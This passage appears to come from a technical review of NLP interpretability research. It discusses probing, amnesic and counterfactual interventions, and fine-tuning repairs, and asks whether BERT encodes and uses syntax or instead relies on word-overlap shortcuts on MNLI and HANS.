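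Low selectivity makes a probe's accuracy weak evidence that the vectors encode syntax, but it doesn't show that they lack it. High selectivity isn't conclusive either, because control tasks mainly detect memorising, and a selective probe could still rely on some other cue, such as how close together two words are.

### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

A probe that finds a pattern after a hundred examples is better evidence that the pattern was already in the vectors than a probe that needs a million, even if both end up equally accurate. Voita and Titov (2020) built a measure on this idea in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

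Suppose Alice and Bob both have the model's vectors for a list of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label that the probe predicts with near certainty takes almost no bits, and one of two equally likely labels takes one bit.

Bob has no trained probe at the start, so Alice sends a first batch of labels without one. Both of them then train identical probes on that batch, and Alice uses hers to send the next batch more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels, $n_1$ items in the first batch and $M$ batches in all, the total is

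$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{M} \; \sum_{j \in \text{batch } b} -\log_2 q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector for item $j$, $y_j$ is its label, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probability that a probe trained on all batches before batch $b$ assigns to the label.

Sending labels for 16 nouns, each either a subject or an object, takes 16 bits without a probe. Suppose one model's vectors separate subjects from objects clearly. The first four labels take 4 bits. A probe trained on those four gives the right label a probability of 90% for each of the next four, which take 0.15 bits each, or 0.6 in all. After training on all eight, the probe gives the right label a probability of 95% for each of the last eight, which together take another 0.6 bits. The total is 5.2 bits.

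Now suppose the pattern is harder to find in a second model's vectors. The probe is still at chance after four labels, so encoding the next four takes 4 bits instead of 0.6. The probe reaches 95% only after those eight labels, and the total is 8.6 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, but the code lengths show that the second one needed more training data.

Voita and Titov also tried a version in which Alice sends the probe along with the labels, so a complicated probe makes the message longer. The two versions gave similar results.

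Using code length instead of accuracy corrected some clear mistakes. ELMo's bottom layer represents words without their context, and a probe with two hidden layers trained on it scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels. But sending the labels took about 173,000 bits for the real task and 302,000 for the random one, which indicates that the layer encoded the real parts of speech better. Code length was also more stable across probe designs. Of ten designs tested on this layer, eight had higher accuracy on the random labels, but none gave them a shorter code.

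The measure also helps show how much pretraining adds. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. Probes for grammatical relations reached 94.0% accuracy on the trained model, with a code length of about 74,000 bits, and 90.3% on the copy, with a code length of about 106,000 bits. Pretraining the upper layers made the relations easier to extract, but by much less than one might guess from the 94.0% score alone.

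Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) took a related approach in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*. They scored each set of vectors together with its best probe, using a Bayesian measure that penalises needless complexity. Random vectors did not beat trained ones on any of the 28 tasks. However, fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, did better than BERT on some tasks about the grammatical features of words. A high score for BERT on a task like that is therefore weak evidence that it grasps sentence structure.

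### Shortcuts in the probing datasets

As with MNLI, a classifier can partly solve some probing datasets without the intended skill. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 edge probing datasets and found that many test items also appear in the training data, always with the same label, so a probe could get them right by memorising them. These repeated items made up 98% of the test items in one part-of-speech dataset, 62% in one on types of grammatical relation and 32% in the one on semantic roles.

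When Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these items, accuracy fell in every dataset, so the original scores were too high. But networks with random weights lost more accuracy than trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as much in eight of those. On the task of dividing sentences into short phrases, for example, a linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy with BERT and 25% with a randomised BERT.

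The artefacts had therefore inflated the scores and hidden part of the real difference between trained and untrained networks. The exceptions were the two datasets that test whether two words are grammatically linked, where the randomised networks' scores did not fall more than the trained networks' scores. That task is the closest of the group to what the structural probe measures, so cleaner data would not necessarily raise every estimate of BERT's advantage.

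### Whether the syntax survives fine-tuning

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the pretrained network, not the fine-tuned classifier that fails HANS. If fine-tuning on MNLI erased the syntactic information, the classifier would lack it even though the pretrained network encoded it. McCoy and colleagues thought this loss unlikely but did not test for it.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared BERT before and after fine-tuning on several tasks, including MNLI. They used probes, a measure of how similar two sets of vectors are, and experiments that disabled parts of the model. Fine-tuning changed BERT's vectors a good deal but did not cause a wholesale loss of linguistic information. It mostly affected the top layers, though training BERT to parse sentences reorganised most of the network. The changes from training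 on MNLI seemed much shallower.

This fits the results of the structural probe, which worked best on the seventh of the smaller BERT's 12 layers, below the layers that fine-tuning changes most. Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had less effect on sentences unlike those in the training data. HANS sentences come from templates and don't much resemble MNLI's telephone calls and travel guides, so fine-tuning may have changed the vectors for HANS sentences less than average.

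The classifier probably still encodes most of the syntax it learned in pretraining. A more direct test would probe fine-tuned copies of BERT on the swapped HANS pairs to see whether they encode who called whom. Even if the middle layers encode this information, it might not reach the top layer, which the output layer uses to compute its answer.

### Newer and larger models

Probing requires access to a model's activations, so the recent evidence comes from openly available models, which are much smaller than the strongest current systems. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) applied the structural probe to Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which have about 7 billion weights each, and to the larger version of BERT. They also used the polar probe, a newer version that reads the type of a grammatical relation from the angle between two words, so it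 can in principle tell a subject from an object.

Both probes recovered syntactic links far better than simple baselines. They also worked about as well on surprising words as on predictable ones, which suggests they weren't just relying on familiar word combinations. But they were strongly biased towards linking words close together. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", moving the verb three words away from its subject cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points. For very deep parts of a syntax tree, the probes did no better than the model's raw vectors.

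The polar probe often failed on sentences with a single prepositional phrase, such as "The mouse by the cat moves". It tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. Errors were more common when the nouns matched in number, as in "The senator near the lawyer danced". The probe thus tended to identify the lawyer as the dancer, which is the same error that the subsequence heuristic produces.

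In the agreement tests, the larger BERT chose the right verb across a prepositional phrase 85% of the time, which suggests that BERT, at least, had the right structure for these sentences even though the probe did not recover it. Diego-Simón and colleagues list several possible causes of the probe's errors: most links in its training data join adjacent words, the models may encode syntax in a form that no linear probe can read, and some errors may come from the models rather than the probe. The first two would make the probe underestimate what the models encode, whereas the worry about memorising was that probes overestimate it.

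Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether models with better probe scores also behave more grammatically. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion weights. They then tested the models on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

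The probe scores barely predicted the results. Over the whole collection, the structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant. Among 13 types of grammatical phenomenon, only one showed a reliable relationship, and that one may be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover similarities between word vectors unrelated to sentence structure. Its score predicted success on a different phenomenon, irregular word forms.

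They also looked at single sentences from four of the hardest sets. For each sentence, they checked whether the structural probe had found the link that should determine which version is grammatical, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and whether the model had preferred the grammatical version. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time for most models, about as often as two coin tosses would. The models did well on BLiMP overall, so they are unlikely to lack syntax altogether. More likely, some of the links the probe reads don't affect a model's choice, or the models rely partly on syntactic information that a linear probe misses.

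## Whether the model uses the syntax it encodes

A probe can read information from a model's activations even if the model's answers never depend on it. To test whether they do, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the output changes.

### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks encode properties that don't help with their task. They selected the 69,652 MNLI training pairs in which the main verbs of the premise and the hypothesis were both in the past tense. Tracking tense doesn't help a network trained only on these pairs, because the tense never varies. They made two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects, and trained the same networks on equally many ordinary MNLI pairs for comparison.

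Probe accuracy was almost the same after both kinds of training. For one typical network, a probe for tense reached 82.8% after training on the past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary ones (guessing gets 50%). A probe for the subject's number reached 78.8% and 79.5%, respectively.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors and the full MNLI training set, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. BERT is a similar case on a larger scale, since it starts training on MNLI with everything it learned in pretraining.

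The sorting was imperfect (the automatic labels agreed with an existing set only 88–89% of the time), so some present-tense pairs probably remained. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors encoded less of this noise, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep information the task doesn't require.

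These networks were older and simpler than BERT, but the result still shows that a model doesn't necessarily rely on information that a probe finds in it.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed deleting a property from BERT's vectors and measuring the damage. For part of speech, the procedure goes like this:

1. Train a linear probe to predict each word's part of speech from its vector in BERT's top layer.
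2. Delete from every vector the directions that the probe relied on. If nouns lay to the right and verbs to the left, for example, this would mean dropping the horizontal coordinate and keeping the vertical one.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, delete its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words, and count how many predictions are still right.

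Deleting any directions might hurt the model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained its last step, to test whether the missing property accounted for the drop in performance.

The table shows percentages. BERT could see the words it was predicting, and got 94% of them right before any deletion.

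| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right, property deleted | Words right, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify where phrases start and end quite well, but deleting this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from deletion, though six is a small number for a correlation.

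However, BERT apparently does use phrase boundaries in its middle layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and deleted the boundary information from those layers instead, accuracy fell somewhat. The top layer still encodes the boundaries, so a claim that a model does not use some information has to specify the layer.

BERT's errors after the deletion also make sense. Without part-of-speech information, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". With the words hidden, its accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

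Grammatical relations are the property most relevant to HANS, but their results are the hardest to interpret. The procedure deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage. With the words hidden, the targeted and random deletions both left BERT with 4.7% accuracy.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and got a worse result for the original method, with random deletion now doing more damage than targeted deletion for both grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech. They then tried two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. For each label, mean projection deletes the one direction that joins the average vector of the words with that label to the average vector of all other words, which makes 41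 deletions for grammatical relations. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could find.

Deleting grammatical relations by mean projection lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, and deleting them with LEACE lowered it to 86.8%. Random deletions of the same size lowered it by less than half a percentage point. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct labels again, accuracy rose to about 97%.

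BERT seems to use grammatical relations when it predicts words, but the effect is about 7 to 15 points, far below the 87 points of the original experiment. The smaller figures are also approximate, because all these methods remove only what a linear probe can detect. Elazar and colleagues also found that BERT can rebuild what they deleted. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

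### Changing a property to a wrong value

If a model uses a property, deleting that property should make the model do worse, but a model can do worse for many reasons. A more precise test is to give the property a specific wrong value and check whether the model makes the error that should follow. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, using sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy".

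In "the skater the officers love is", the verb "is" falls outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". Suppose BERT has to predict that verb, and someone edits its activations to represent the verb as inside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, the edit should make it more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

To find the directions to edit, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The same words appeared in both positions, and every verb was in the past tense, so the directions were unlikely to carry information about singular and plural. They then replaced the vector $h$ of the missing verb with

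$$h' = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} s_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the part of the vector that lies along the $i$-th of eight directions, and $h_N$ is the rest of the vector, which the edit leaves unchanged. Each $s_i$ is 1 or −1, whichever makes the $i$-th probe place the verb inside the clause. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and was 4 in the main experiments.

The edit raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points, from a baseline of 8%. The reverse edit, which marked the verb more firmly as outside the clause, lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT got wrong before the edit, the reverse edit lowered it by up to 16 points.

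In the control tests, the edits had little effect, as expected, when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions found from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. Probes could detect the clause boundaries in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers had the predicted effects.

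This is good evidence that pretrained BERT correctly uses some of the syntax it encodes. It doesn't show that the classifier made by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI does so when it judges implication. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested testing this by swapping the encoded roles of the one who acts and the one acted upon, and seeing how a model's answers on HANS change.

Such an experiment could distinguish unused information from masked information. Suppose the premise is "The judge called the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer called the judge". Researchers could edit the hypothesis's activations to mark the judge as the caller, so that the two sentences match in meaning as far as the activations go. The classifier's score for "entailment" should then rise if it uses roles at all, so if the score doesn't change, the roles are probably unused.

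An unchanged score would still be weaker evidence than a change. The edit is linear but feeds into nonlinear layers, so, as Ravfogel and colleagues warn, a negative result might only mean that the edit missed the form in which the model uses the information.

### Competence as dependence on the right properties

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, built a definition of competence on interventions like these. Their idea is that some properties of an input determine the right answer and others are incidental. A competent model's answers should change when someone edits the first kind, and stay the same when someone edits the second. In symbols, the competence of a model $M$ at a task $T$ is

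$$C_T(M \mid G_T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\; S\big(M(x \mid do(z)),\; G_T(x \mid do(z))\big)$$

$G_T$ describes which properties determine the answer, and $do(z)$ is an edit that sets the properties to $z$. $S$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar the model's answer is to the one $G_T$ prescribes. The score is the average of $S$ over inputs and edits.

Applied to HANS, this would treat who did what to whom as the determining property and word overlap as incidental. A classifier that relied on overlap would get a low competence score even with 84% accuracy on MNLI, which seems right.

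Davies and colleagues tested word meaning rather than syntax. They used 14 tasks in which BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, fill in a missing word, as in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light" (device). Each task depends on one relation, such as being a kind of something or part of something. For each relation, they trained a probe with a hidden layer, then altered the model's vectors to change the probe's prediction, shifting each dimension by at most 0.1. Because the probe can be nonlinear, this method can target information that the earlier methods miss.

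BERT and RoBERTa were equally accurate, at 31%, but BERT scored 0.381 for competence and RoBERTa 0.334. BERT also had the higher competence score on 12 of the 14 tasks. A model whose answers change after every edit would be right about one relation in 14, so Davies and colleagues compare these scores with a baseline of 0.071.

That baseline makes both models look better than they should. If the score weights the 14 relations equally, as the figure of 0.071 implies, then a model whose answers never changed after an edit would be right about the other 13 and score about 0.93. A high score could mean that a model depends on the right property, or just that the edits were too weak to affect it. BERT's lead over RoBERTa might partly reflect a difference in how easily their vectors are disturbed. The definition is appealing, but it would be more informative to report separately how often the answer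 changes when it should and how often it stays the same when it should.

### Interventions that mislead

All of this assumes that an edit changes the intended property and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well edits to BERT live up to that. They used sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door", in which the number of "boy" should determine the verb and the number of "keys" should not. After each edit, separately trained probes checked two things. Completeness is how fully the edit changed the target property, and selectivity (in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's) is how far it left the other property alone. With $C$ for completeness and $S$ for selectivity, reliability is their harmonic mean:

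$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

This penalizes a method that is good at only one of them. For example, an edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has zero reliability.

Every method traded off one quality against the other, and none was reliable in all layers. Setting a property to a new value was far more reliable than deleting it, so Ravfogel and colleagues' results deserve more weight than the original amnesic experiments. More reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's answers, as one would expect if BERT was using the property.

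More worryingly, an edit may create a dependence that was not there before. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. Given a number $x$, its three hidden units take the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always 0, so the copied value comes only from the third.

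The network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when it is 5. Researchers often test a direction by patching, which means copying the value along that direction from one run into another. If they copy the direction halfway between the first two units from the second run into the first, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if they had copied the input itself. This happens because the patch connects the first unit, which varies with the input, to the second, which can affect the output. In normal operation, the network does not store its input in these two units and use it from there, although the patch makes it look as though it does.

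Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off as John is handing something to someone, the model fills in "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. They searched one component in the eighth layer for a direction that seemed to carry this information. Patching that direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but patching the whole component slightly strengthened the preference. When they kept only the part of the direction connected to the component's output, the effect shrank to 13.5%.

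They also found a direction in the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to) that passed these checks. Patching it made the model choose the wrong name 75% of the time, and still did so 63% of the time after they removed the direction's disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are real facts about how networks spread information over many units, and that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. The third unit in the copying network clearly carries the input, but it would fail the test, because patching only the part of it that counts as connected from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues add that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the chosen name only 4.2% of the time, which they take to mean that the search found nothing.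 Makelov and colleagues think the shift in preference still matters, because three components with effects of that size could together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues are right that the test can reject a good direction. But competence requires that the model depend on the information when nobody is interfering, and the copying network shows that a successful patch doesn't prove that it does. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) treats this as a real problem. Its method patches the residual stream and looks for directions that vary independently of one another, not for those with the largest effect.

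The relative-clause experiment is fairly safe by these standards. Ravfogel and colleagues chose directions by what those directions encoded, without searching for a large effect on the verb, and they edited the whole vector that one layer passes to the next. But multiplying the edited part by 4 may well push the vector outside its normal range, where inactive pathways are more of a concern. They report similar trends with other multipliers, which eases this concern somewhat.

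### A general rule that something else overrides

The most favourable interpretation of a shortcut failure is that the model has learned a valid method but another process outweighs it. Millière and Rathkopf give a clear example of such interference in networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock (9 + 5 = 2).

A network trained on some of the possible sums can memorise their answers, but that doesn't help it with sums it hasn't seen. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments by Nanda and colleagues in which a network went on to develop a circuit (a group of connected parts that together carry out a computation) for adding any two numbers. Its answers to new sums could still be poor at that point, because the memorised answers continued to affect its output. The circuit improved its accuracy on new sums only after a later phase of training had removed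 the memorised answers. A researcher who tested the network just before then would have seen it fail and might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't add.

Interference can also persist after training. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Zhong and colleagues in which trained networks contained several methods for doing the same sums, and they suggest that a cruder method could worsen the performance of a network that also contained a better one.

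These networks prove that a competence can be masked, but they differ from BERT in ways that make them an uncertain guide to it. Modular addition has an exact solution, so researchers can recognise the general circuit. No one has a comparably complete account of how a network should judge implication in English. The networks also no longer needed the memorised sums once they could add, whereas the overlap rule is right on about nine in ten of the MNLI pairs it covers, so training puts little pressure on BERT to drop it.

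The third and most important difference is that the addition network learned its general method on the task it was failing, whereas BERT learned its syntax by predicting missing words. Evidence that BERT uses syntax to predict words is not evidence that it has a circuit for using syntax to judge implication. Without such a circuit, the shortcut has nothing to override, and the syntactic information is unused in those judgments rather than masked.

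*The Heuristic Core* (2024) compares subnetworks, smaller networks contained in the full one, in models fine-tuned on MNLI. Some subnetworks generalise beyond the shortcuts and others don't, but they all share nine attention heads, the components that move information between words, so they are not separate, rival circuits. Most of the nine heads follow simple patterns, consistent with computing shallow features. Yet disabling some of them made the full model worse at the cases where the shortcut misleads.

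Disabling parts of the shortcut sometimes hurt performance on those cases, which suggests that the better behaviour builds on the same shallow features. If the shortcut and the general rule were separate, disabling parts of the shortcut should have helped, as removing the memorised sums did. The dependence makes some sense, since a model has to match up the words of two sentences before it can compare their roles. It also makes it less likely that removing the shortcut from a model like BERT would reveal a finished competence.

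### A shortcut that becomes easier to read

Training can weaken a shortcut's hold on a model's answers without removing the information behind it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied versions of BERT whose training discouraged shortcuts. In one common method, a weak model learns the shortcut first, and the main model then pays less attention to the pairs that the weak model gets right. The training error for each pair is

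$$-(1 - p_b)^{\gamma} \log p_m$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\gamma = 2$, a pair that the weak model gets right with 95% confidence has only 0.0025 of its usual weight. A pair to which the weak model gives 10% keeps 0.81 of it.

Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes to predict whether all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, using the single vector from which the classifier computes its answer. They measured compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. Higher compression means the information is easier to extract from the vector. The accuracy columns cover only the HANS pairs where the rule in question gives the wrong answer.

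| Version of BERT | Compression, overlap | HANS accuracy, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS accuracy, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 39 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning against shortcuts | 4.8 | 75 | 4.6 | 46 |

Every method tested on MNLI raised both accuracy on these pairs and the compression of overlap information, and increasing $\gamma$ made the overlap even easier to read. But on SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, two methods improved accuracy on HANS without making overlap easier to read. For negation words on MNLI, the methods that improved accuracy most were not the ones that made the shortcut easiest to read.

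The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a model has to detect word overlap before it can treat overlapping pairs with more care. But a model could also have simply learned to answer "entailment" less often whenever the words overlap, which would also raise accuracy on the misleading half of HANS. Accuracy on the other half would help distinguish the two explanations.

Mendelson and Belinkov also checked whether these versions encoded more grammar. Compression for the number of the subject was 2.11 in pretrained BERT, 1.83 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.96 on average after fine-tuning against shortcuts. Compression for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped fell from 2.41 to 1.61 with ordinary fine-tuning and was 1.67 in the other versions, not far above the 1.39 of a network with random weights. So fine-tuning left much less information about word order in the vector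 that determines the answer, though the layers below may still have held it. The versions that did better on HANS had recovered very little of this information, so any real improvement in their judgments probably came from using what they already encoded differently.

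## Repairs from a small number of training examples

Fine-tuning against shortcuts changes how a model learns from its whole training set. A simpler repair is to keep the ordinary training method and add a few examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a test. The name compares the model to a patient who receives a small amount of a pathogen. The procedure has four steps:

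1. Train a model on an ordinary dataset such as MNLI.
2. Measure its accuracy on the ordinary test set and on a harder "challenge" set. The difference is the performance gap.
3. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples, from a handful up to 1,000.
4. Measure both accuracies again, on examples the model hasn't seen.

Liu and colleagues describe three clear outcomes.

- The gap closes and ordinary accuracy holds up. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model can handle the hard cases.
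- Neither accuracy changes. The weakness probably lies in the model.
- Ordinary accuracy falls, whether or not the gap closes. The challenge set conflicts with the original data in some way, perhaps because it has regularities of its own.

They tried the method on ESIM and DA, two of the older models in the HANS experiments, with five challenge sets that other researchers had built.

| Challenge set | What is different | Performance gap | Ordinary accuracy |
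|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "And true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | 100 examples close over 90% of it for ESIM | Stays high |
| Negation | "And false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | 100 examples close over 90% of it for ESIM | Stays high |
| Spelling | A misspelling, such as "ordets" for "orders" | Stays mostly open | Unchanged |
| Length | "And true is true" five times at the end of the premise | Stays mostly open | Unchanged |
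| Numbers | Pairs about quantities | 100 examples close it for ESIM, 750 for DA | Falls substantially |

A model could close the word-overlap gap just by learning to disregard the added phrase, which is the same in every pair. DA also closed the gap quickly, and it can't have used syntax because it doesn't receive the order of the words. The test is also much easier than HANS, where the model has to work out who did what. So although a hundred examples is less than 0.03% of MNLI, the result isn't strong evidence of an ability that the training data had failed to bring out.

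The spelling gap persisted even in a version of ESIM that reads words letter by letter. Liu and colleagues call this a fundamental weakness of the model. That seems too strong, because misspellings take a different form each time and a thousand examples may be too few.

Training on a few examples can also make a model look more competent than it is, as the numerical test shows. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and found that three rules get 82% of the 7,596 pairs right without any arithmetic. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", the answer is "contradiction". If the hypothesis contains either phrase, the answer is "neutral". If only the premise does, the answer is "entailment".

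Something similar happened with a reading test in which each passage ends with a misleading sentence. Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed more than 60% of one model's gap, but Liu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to distrust the end of the passage. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, checked this with another model by shuffling the sentences. After 700 training examples, the model's score rose from 71 to 81 on the original test but only from 69 to 74 on the shuffled one. Less than half of the gain remained when the misleading sentence was no longer always last.

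### Retraining on examples like those in HANS

The 30,000 examples that McCoy and colleagues added to MNLI were new sentences of the same thirty types as HANS. BERT's perfect score afterwards is weak evidence about its pretraining, because ESIM, which had trained only on MNLI, did almost as well. Even DA reached 100% on the constituent cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, since words such as "unless" and "probably" can be enough to identify the right one. It got only 26% on the corresponding overlap cases.

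McCoy and colleagues then retrained each model five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty types and testing it on those six. The table shows percentage accuracy on some of the withheld types where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

| Withheld type | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | 0 | 96 | 71 | 97 |
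| Relative clause | 0 | 4 | 2 | 84 |
| Conjunction | 0 | 44 | 0 | 8 |
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ESIM handled swaps and prepositional phrases as well as BERT did, so about 24,000 examples were enough to teach it something general. Transfer after training on that many examples doesn't show that a model had already learned the syntax.

The results on relative clauses are better evidence for BERT. In that run, all the remaining added examples with relative clauses had the label "entailment", so the models could learn to treat a relative clause as a sign of entailment. ESIM and SPINN behaved as if they had learned this, and BERT mostly did not. Pretraining may well explain the difference, but BERT also has a different design, so a cleaner comparison would vary only the amount of pretraining.

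The zeros for passives are harder to interpret. One run left misleading passives out of training, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers", but kept the valid ones. Another run did the reverse, and BERT got 0% on the valid passives. In both runs, BERT apparently learned to give every passive the one label it had seen. That is a failure to generalise, but BERT could label the training passives correctly without distinguishing who helped whom. The same problem affects the conjunctions.

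BERT also improved on a test of comparatives, a construction that HANS doesn't include. After training on all thirty types, its accuracy on pairs where word overlap misleads rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Swapping subjects and objects

Min and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between the two explanations of BERT's failure. A few examples of one construction should help BERT with other constructions under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, but hardly at all under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis.

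They made the examples from MNLI, so the vocabulary and sentence structures differed from HANS. In their most successful method, a program took a hypothesis such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and made it the premise. It then swapped the subject and object to make the new hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair "neutral". Some of the new sentences were odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"), and a few labels were wrong. For example, if a buyer met a seller, the seller also met the buyer, so that pair should not have been labeled "neutral".

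Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set. They compared these models with the hundred copies of BERT trained on MNLI alone. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. On the overlap cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, average accuracy rose from 28% with MNLI alone to 46% with 101 added pairs, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215.

The table breaks this down by construction. The last column shows how often BERT wrongly rejected valid pairs of the same kind after training with the largest set.

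| Construction | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 | Valid pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 | 14 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 | 11 |
| Conjunction | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 | 34 |
| Passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 | 33 |

The 405 pairs amount to about 0.1% of MNLI, yet they had most of the effect of the full 1,215. The gains on relative clauses and prepositional phrases are the main support for the Missed Connection Hypothesis, because the program only swapped subjects and objects.

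A control experiment makes it less likely that just any change to word order would have worked. Min and colleagues scrambled the words of both sentences in each pair and labeled the pairs at random. BERT trained with these examples scored 26%, 19% and 35% on misleading overlap cases for the three set sizes, no real improvement on the original 28%.

Some of the gain, though, came from BERT becoming more likely to reject any pair with overlapping words. On pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer, accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. BERT still became much better at telling valid inferences from invalid ones in some constructions. With relative clauses, it rejected 83% of the invalid pairs and 11% of the valid ones, up from 33% and 1% before the extra training.

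Passives show no such improvement. BERT ended up rejecting 33% of the valid ones and only 13% of the invalid ones, so it did worse than if it had ignored the roles. It might have learned a new shortcut, answering "non-entailment" when two nouns change places. The nouns change places in all the added examples and also in valid passive pairs, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", but they keep their order in invalid passives.

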